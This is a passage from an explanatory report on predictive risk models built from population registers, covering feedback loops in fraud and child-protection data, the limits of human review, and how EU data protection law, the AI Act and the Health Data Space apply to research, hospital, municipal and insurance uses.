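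The first step, from 100 to 350 people, is a substantial gain, even though the model is wrong about most of the people it selects. This partly answers the objection that lives are hard to predict, since a false alarm here only gives someone a place they needed less. But the calculation covers only who enters the programme, and reaching more people has no benefit if the programme does not help them find work.

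The strongest direct evidence in favour of risk scores comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised field experiment that gave some workers an algorithm's risk score when they assessed reports about children. Hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 29 percent. Workers with the tool also did better than the tool would have done alone. Injury admissions are a more convincing measure than the outcomes used to train Decision Support, because child protection workers do not decide which injured children go to hospital.

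Another American system, Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, did not reduce later maltreatment, according to a study cited in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023). Whether a risk score helps children seems to depend on the tool, the workers and the help available, so a positive trial in one place would not justify using a different model in Denmark. The randomised trial planned for Decision Support could have provided Danish evidence, but the project gave up testing on real cases before the trial began.

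### How acting on a score changes the later data

Once an authority acts on a score, its records no longer show what would have happened if it had not acted. A model trained or tested on those records can appear better or worse than it is.

In child protection, a high score may lead a caseworker to place a child outside the home. Decision Support's developers counted a placement as maltreatment, so that decision would make the prediction look correct. Hansen and colleagues call this self-validation. The audit could not measure whether it happened. A pilot of 208 cases would have had little effect on national data, but the effect could be much larger if the tool were in regular use across the country.

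Successful support can cause a retrained model to underestimate risk. Suppose 300 of 1,000 high-risk children would come to harm without support, and support reduces this to 150. A model retrained on the new records would estimate the risk for such children at 15 percent, half the risk without support. If the authority then withdrew support because the risk seemed low, the number harmed could rise back to 300.

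Fraud records depend on where investigators look. Imagine two groups of 10,000 claimants, with 2 percent of each group breaking the rules. An agency investigates 800 people in group A and 200 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People breaking the rules | 200 | 200 |
| People investigated | 800 | 200 |
| Cases found | 16 | 4 |
| Cases found per 100 investigations | 2 | 2 |

Four fifths of the known cases are in group A. If the agency distributes next year's investigations in the same proportion, it will find the same pattern again, which will seem to confirm its choice. The last row shows the mistake, but the agency can calculate that row only if it has kept a record of everyone it investigated. Udbetaling Danmark's practice of overwriting its high-risk list is therefore a problem. Deleting old suspicions protects the people on the list, but it also removes information that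 auditors would need. The agency could keep group totals instead, as Amnesty International recommends.

Even with good records, an agency cannot tell how much fraud exists among people it does not investigate. To find out, it has to check a small random sample of claimants regardless of their scores. It would investigate some honest people without any suspicion, but this would spread the burden evenly and show whether the model finds more fraud than random selection does.

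### Why human review may not correct the errors

Udbetaling Danmark's main safeguard is the caseworker who reviews each flagged case. A careful reviewer can dismiss a false alarm before someone loses a benefit. But the claimant is already under investigation by then, and the reviewer does not see the people the model failed to flag. Correcting individual cases shows that one group is flagged too often only if someone counts the corrections by group.

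Reviewers may also give the score too much weight. In the Decision Support pilot, caseworkers rated each case from 1 to 10 before seeing the tool's score, and they changed their rating in 21 percent of cases after seeing it. One caseworker raised the rating for a 16-year-old reported for a crime from 4 to 8 after the tool gave a 10. The pilot did not establish which ratings were right, so it is unknown whether this change was a mistake. In the case of the two-year-old, the caseworker kept a rating of 9 although the tool gave a 1, which probably prevented a serious mistake.

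Workers using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the Pennsylvania system that inspired Decision Support, reduced the racial bias of its recommendations by overriding some of them. In the American experiment reported in *Better Together?*, workers had information that the algorithm lacked and understood what data it used, and the paper describes both as important to their success.

Danish fraud investigators can collect further facts about a claimant, but according to Amnesty International, Udbetaling Danmark gives municipalities the list of people to investigate without explaining how the models work. An investigator may therefore find a foreign bank account and treat it as new evidence of fraud, without knowing that the same account helped put the claimant on the list.

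## European law applied to four uses of a register model

Suppose the statistics office of an EU country trains a model like life2vec on its registers to estimate each adult's chance of dying within four years. A research team, a hospital, a municipality and a life insurer all want to use it. EU law neither bans nor approves such a model in general. It is fairly clear about the research team's use but much less clear about the other three, partly because several of the relevant rules do not apply yet.

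### Which rules apply in December 2026

Three EU regulations matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties according to what an AI system is for, with the heaviest duties for uses on its high-risk list. The European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025 creates a common procedure for researchers, authorities and companies to apply to reuse health data.

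The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. It is easy to confuse with another reform that has almost the same name. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Most of the standards are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one as published.

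The other reform is still a proposal to amend the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states want to keep the present definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the current GDPR still governs all four uses.

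| Rules | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR | In force, amendments under negotiation |
| AI Act: research exemption and social scoring ban | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act: high-risk rules for public benefits and for life and health insurance | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk rules for regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
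| Health Data Space: reuse of most health data | Starts on 26 March 2029 |
| Health Data Space: reuse of genetic data and of social and economic data related to health | Starts on 26 March 2031 |

The AI Act leaves data protection law, including the GDPR, as it was, apart from narrow exceptions such as one for bias checks. A use missing from the Act's high-risk list can therefore still be illegal under data protection law.

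### Research on population averages

The research team wants to know, for example, whether machine operators die earlier than office workers with the same income. EU law allows such research without each person's consent, but doctors and patients may still object, as the dispute over Foresight in England shows.

The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers scientific research and statistics, provided that EU or national law authorises the work and requires safeguards. The GDPR also treats research as compatible with the data's original purpose, so records that a hospital made for treatment may go into a training set. Researchers must still use no more personal data than they need and pseudonymise it where they can. National law may limit people's rights to see their data or object to the research.

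These privileges depend on the results staying general. A recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law) describes statistical results as aggregate data that are not used for decisions about a particular person. The Danish data protection act has a similar rule that is binding. Under it, data processed only for research or statistics may not later be used for another purpose. The team may therefore publish death rates by occupation, but it may not tell a hospital which machine operators had the highest scores.

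The EU Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* made it less certain whether such a team handles personal data at all. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that pseudonymised data remain personal for an organisation that holds the key, but may not be personal for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone.

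On this reasoning, a statistics office that holds the key is processing personal data when it trains the model. A visiting researcher without the key could argue that the GDPR does not apply to them. This argument is weak for life sequences, because a few dated events can single out a person. It is stronger if the researcher works in a closed system, cannot bring in outside data and faces penalties for attempting re-identification. The Court has not ruled on such a case, so a research team would be unwise to rely on the argument.

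The AI Act exempts models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exemption would end if the office gave the same model to a hospital for use on patients. Other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when researchers use them, according to a recital published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Producing official statistics is arguably not scientific research, but this would have few consequences because the high-risk list does not mention statistics.

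From 2029 the team could also request hospital data through the Health Data Space, whose permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms. Researchers will have to work in a secure environment and may take out only non-personal results. They could take out the trained model only if it counts as anonymous.

The Health Data Space also lets residents opt out of the reuse of their health data, a right that Danish register research does not generally offer today. National law may override the opt-out for some important public purposes. It is unclear how many people will opt out, and whether countries with long-established registers will send researchers through the new procedure or keep their own.

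### A hospital inviting people at high risk

The hospital wants to run the model on residents of its region and invite the 1,000 people with the highest risk to a check-up. The GDPR allows the use of health data for preventive medicine if EU or national law provides for it and the staff have a duty of secrecy. A hospital that uses only its own patient records therefore faces a fairly low legal risk.

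The hospital could not simply ask the statistics office for a list of names, because Danish law bans using research data for other purposes. The health minister can make an exception when a person's vital interests require it, but this would suit a researcher who finds signs of an untreated cancer better than a routine list of people with a raised risk. More realistically, the office would export the model and the hospital would run it on its own files. But hospitals do not hold everyone's wages and occupations, and tax authorities did not collect these for medical purposes, so the hospital would need a law that gave it access.

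#### When a job becomes health data

A 2022 ruling by the Court of Justice makes it harder for a hospital to argue that wages and occupations are not health data and need no special protection. A Lithuanian ethics commission had published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The Court held that publishing a partner's name counted as processing sensitive data because the name could indirectly reveal sexual orientation.

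In the *Lindenapotheke* judgment of October 2024, the Court applied similar reasoning to orders for medicines from an online pharmacy. It held that the orders were health data, even though customers might have been buying for someone else, because a probable link to a person's health was enough.

A score that estimates someone's risk of death from their job and income probably counts as health data by this standard. It is less clear when the job and income data themselves become health data. Life2vec predicted death fairly well from labour records alone, so if data counted whenever someone could infer health from it, nearly every wage register would be a health register. A narrower reading would apply the protection only to organisations that make or intend to make the inference. This seems more workable, but the Court has not ruled on a statistical prediction of this kind.

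#### Screening, high-risk systems and medical devices

The GDPR's limits on automated decisions cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Inviting someone to a free check-up probably does not have such an effect, but refusing someone a check-up because of a low score might.

The AI Act makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, places a system outside the high-risk entry on public services if it only identifies people who need preventive care and nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude people. The page classes a system that also checks whether a person is eligible for screening as high-risk. The hospital has only 1,000 appointments and would give them to the people with the highest scores, so its model would influence access to care. The model would probably be high-risk from December 2027 if the hospital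 is a public authority or acts for one.

The model could also be a medical device, a term that in EU law covers software whose intended medical purposes include predicting disease. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), emergency triage tools that qualify as devices must comply with both medical device law and the AI Act. The same would apply to a preventive tool that needs an outside body's approval as a device, though the AI Act's high-risk rules for such products start only in August 2028. If a hospital used the score to decide whose heart to examine, the developer would find it hard to argue that the model is not a device because death from any cause is not a disease.

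#### The interest in not knowing

Even a lawful invitation can tell people something they did not want to know. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty that Denmark and Finland have ratified, entitles people to information about their health but also protects their wish not to receive it. The Health Data Space similarly lets people ask not to be told about important health findings that researchers make by chance.

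These rights work best when a patient and a doctor are already discussing a test. Hardly anyone has told a hospital whether they want to hear about a predicted early death, and a letter asking them would suggest that something is wrong. The hospital therefore has to decide whether to contact people before it knows what most of them want.

The case for contacting them is that a missed chance to prevent a death is much worse than an unwelcome letter. Suppose that 1.5 percent of all residents and 8 percent of flagged residents would die within four years, as in the earlier estimate for life2vec, and that a check-up would prevent one in eight of these deaths:

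| | 1,000 random residents | 1,000 flagged residents |
|---|---|---|
| Would die without a check-up | 15 | 80 |
| Deaths prevented | about 2 | 10 |
| Would survive anyway | 985 | 920 |

With the same number of appointments, the model would help prevent about five times as many deaths. Saving ten lives would be a strong reason to accept some anxiety among the 920 people who would have survived anyway.

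The assumption that a check-up prevents one death in eight is weak. In a 2019 Cochrane review of randomised trials, Krogsbøll, Jørgensen and Gøtzsche found that general health checks had little or no effect on the number of deaths. Those trials did not select people with a model like this, so a targeted check-up might work better, but the hospital would have to show that. If the check-ups prevented no deaths, the letters would cause worry without any benefit.

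A prediction of death from any cause is a poor basis for an invitation because it does not indicate what to treat. Some of the deaths would be accidents, which no examination can prevent. The duty to help is much stronger for a specific, treatable risk, such as untreated high blood pressure. The hospital could train a separate model for that purpose and explain in the letter that a blood pressure test may be useful. This would tell people what they need to know to decide, without giving them an estimate of how long they will live.

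The hospital would find it harder to defend keeping a death score on file while describing the letter as a routine invitation. Under the GDPR, patients can request the data a hospital holds about them, and some would discover the score that way. The safest course is not to calculate it. The hospital should also let residents refuse to be scored, since they can ignore an invitation only after learning that they were sent one.

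### A municipality ranking people for investigation

The municipality wants to select benefit claimants for a fraud check, or families for a visit from child protection officers. A public authority needs a basis in law for this and cannot rely on a general interest in efficiency. The municipality could not obtain the scores from the statistics office, but it could run an exported model on its own files, as two Danish municipalities did with a much simpler formula.

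#### Who makes the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. A municipality might argue that Article 22 does not apply because its caseworkers make the decisions and the model only ranks the files.

The Court of Justice narrowed this defence in December 2023. A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA refused to explain the details of the calculation and said that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have had to explain the outcome, because SCHUFA had not refused the loan and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

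A municipality that investigated the 100 highest-scoring claimants without considering anything else would be drawing strongly on the score, so it would need a law that authorises automated decisions and protects the people concerned, for instance by letting them contest the result. If the model used hospital records, the law would also have to serve a substantial public interest.

The Court did not define how much reliance is too much. One possible test is how often caseworkers depart from the ranking and whether they have the time and information to do so. Opening an investigation also might not affect a person significantly enough, since the investigator may find nothing wrong and close the case. Someone whose benefit stops during the investigation would have a much stronger claim.

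#### The SyRI judgment

The closest precedent is SyRI (System Risk Indication), a Dutch system that let authorities combine data on work, taxes, benefits, debts, housing and other subjects to identify people who might be committing fraud. The government did not disclose the risk model or its indicators, and did not automatically tell people that the system had flagged them. Authorities used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods.

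In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that authorities could use new technology for it. But because SyRI was so secret, neither the court nor the people concerned could check whether it was proportionate or discriminated against poorer people and immigrants. The court considered that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, but did not decide whether it was an automated decision under the GDPR.

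A register model would probably be harder to defend than SyRI. The Dutch government chose not to publish SyRI's indicators, though it could have. With a transformer, a municipality could publish every parameter and still be unable to tell a claimant clearly why she ranked above her neighbour. A short list of relevant facts, such as two conflicting addresses, would be easier to defend, even if it predicted fraud somewhat less accurately.

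The judgment is a limited precedent because it comes from a lower national court and the Dutch state did not appeal, so no higher court considered the reasoning. If another country passed a similar law with better safeguards, its courts could reach a different result.

#### Social scoring and the high-risk list

The AI Act's ban on social scoring already applies. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 24*, a system is banned only if it evaluates people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics and the score leads to unfavourable treatment. That treatment must either occur in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The ban covers both public and private organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

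Under this test, the model's inputs matter. For a claim for unemployment benefit, a model that reads whole life sequences would use wage records, which are clearly related to the claim, but also a psychiatric admission ten years ago, which is not. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that the ban covers welfare agencies that use unrelated data, such as race or origin, to score people. However, the European Commission's guidelines on the ban are not binding, and it is unclear whether being investigated is itself unfavourable treatment.

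If the ban does not apply, the fraud model will be high-risk from December 2027. In a nearly identical example, the European Commission classes a system that flags benefit applications for closer review as high-risk because the flag can delay or suspend a payment, even though a human case handler decides whether there was fraud. The municipality and its supplier would have to document the model, test its accuracy, manage its risks and arrange human oversight. Public authorities that already use such a system have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

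The child protection model is harder to classify. The list of high-risk uses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* covers eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services" but does not mention child protection. If the municipality used the ranking to allocate scarce family support, the model would resemble the Commission's example of a high-risk system that distributes home care. If it used the same ranking to choose which families to investigate, the families would not be applying for a benefit, so the entry might not cover that use. The AI Act could therefore impose fewer duties on the more intrusive use. This looks like a mistake in the list, although the GDPR and the right to private life would still apply.

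The European Union's 2026 reform helps with both models by extending an exception that lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The exception now also covers authorities that use an AI system someone else developed. They must show that other data would not be enough, keep the sensitive data secure, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Authorities can now less easily claim that the law prevents them from holding the data they need to check for discrimination, but they do not have to use the exception.

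### A life insurer setting prices

The insurer wants to charge each applicant according to the model's estimate. Of the four uses, this one is most clearly barred from access to the registers. The GDPR's research provisions do not cover pricing, and from 2029 the Health Data Space rules will prohibit anyone from using data obtained through it to refuse insurance or change premiums.

An example shows what is at stake. Suppose that a policy pays 100,000 euros if the customer dies within four years, and that the insurer has no costs or profits. With an average risk of 1.5 percent, everyone would pay 1,500 euros. If the insurer priced by a model with the sensitivity and specificity estimated earlier for life2vec (69 and 88 percent), the premiums would be:

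| Group, per 100,000 customers | People | Deaths | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12,855 | 1,035 | about 8,050 euros |
| Not flagged | 87,145 | 465 | about 530 euros |

Flagged customers would pay about 15 times as much as the others, although more than nine in ten of them would survive. On average, each group would pay for its own deaths, so the insurer would call the prices fair. But such prices would split the common risk pool that life2vec's developers want to protect.

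Insurers have a serious counterargument. If customers could learn their own risk and insurers could not, high-risk people would buy more cover and low-risk people less. Premiums would rise, and more low-risk customers would leave. This problem, known as adverse selection, is a good reason to let insurers ask about existing illnesses, but a much weaker reason to let them use a register model as long as customers cannot see its estimates either. The hospital's letters would change that, because a recipient could buy a large policy the next day.

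#### A model built from the insurer's own data

An insurer barred from using the registers could still train a model on its own customers' files, which the GDPR does not prohibit outright. The insurer would normally need an applicant's explicit consent to use health data. This consent is a doubtful protection, since someone who needs life insurance for a mortgage may feel unable to refuse. If the insurer set the price without human involvement, the applicant could demand that a person review the decision. The *SCHUFA* judgment would also apply if a separate company calculated the scores and the insurer relied heavily on them.

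Danish insurance law adds a stronger limit by barring insurers from asking for or using information that can reveal a person's genes and risk of developing diseases, except for information about current and past health. The rule arose from concern about genetic tests. It is unsettled whether it also covers a risk that a model infers from someone's job and address, although the purpose would be much the same.

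Sex is a clearer case. The Court of Justice's 2011 *Test-Achats* judgment barred insurers from using sex to set individual premiums in new contracts from December 2012. Being male was one of the strongest predictors of early death in life2vec, so an insurer would have to remove sex from the inputs. The model could then partly reconstruct it from occupation. Insurers may use a factor correlated with sex if it is a real risk in its own right, as heavy lifting might be, but a neural network does not separate the effect of the work itself from the effect of the sex of the people who do it.

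#### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk uses but does not ban them. The European Commission gives the example of a system that estimates each applicant's probability of death. This entry does not cover a system that only helps an insurer design new products, without assessing individual applicants.

It is still uncertain whether insurers' pricing models fall within the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on life and health insurance, but a final version has apparently not appeared. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), a summary for European actuaries, explains that the guidelines will determine whether these models are covered. The answer depends largely on the definition of an AI system, because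 insurers have long set prices with regressions that some people would not call AI.

The transitional rules leave a larger gap. Under the European Union's 2026 changes, a high-risk system already in use on 2 December 2027 has to meet the high-risk requirements only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest, but this deadline doesn't cover private companies. A private insurer that introduced a pricing model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting the requirements, provided it didn't significantly change the design.

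Insurers can also benefit from register data through published research. If the research team reports death rates by occupation, income and municipality, an insurer may read them like anyone else. The figures are not personal data, so data protection law does not restrict them until the insurer applies them to an applicant. Controlling access to the registers therefore cannot fully prevent insurers from benefiting, but this is no reason to stop publishing averages, which also help to show where working conditions are killing people.

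### Agencies with their own laws, and countries outside the EU

The Health Data Space regulation prohibits using health data for decisions that harm a person, but only if the data were obtained through the regulation's new procedure. It leaves in place national laws that give public bodies access to health data for their own tasks, and a benefits agency is most likely to rely on such a law. If a parliament lets the agency link hospital records, the agency does not need a permit and the prohibition does not apply. The GDPR also allows national law to authorise new uses and automated decisions, as long as the law is proportionate and includes safeguards.

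Courts can still strike down such a law, as the Dutch court did, but only if someone brings a case, and people who do not know that a model ranked them are unlikely to bring one. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system on its list contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The 2026 reform left the start date of that right unchanged but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful that anyone can enforce the right before December 2027.

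Outside the EU, Norway and Iceland apply the GDPR through the European Economic Area agreement, and the AI Act applies to them only through that agreement. A 2025 UK law loosened the limits on automated decisions that do not use sensitive data such as health records. All three countries are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, so people there could use the arguments that succeeded against SyRI, although a Dutch district court's judgment would not bind their courts.

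None of these rules apply to an American insurer that scores Americans with data from brokers. The GDPR would apply if the company offered policies to people in the EU, and the AI Act would apply if it used the scores there. Neither would stop it from using life2vec's published method on its customers in the United States.
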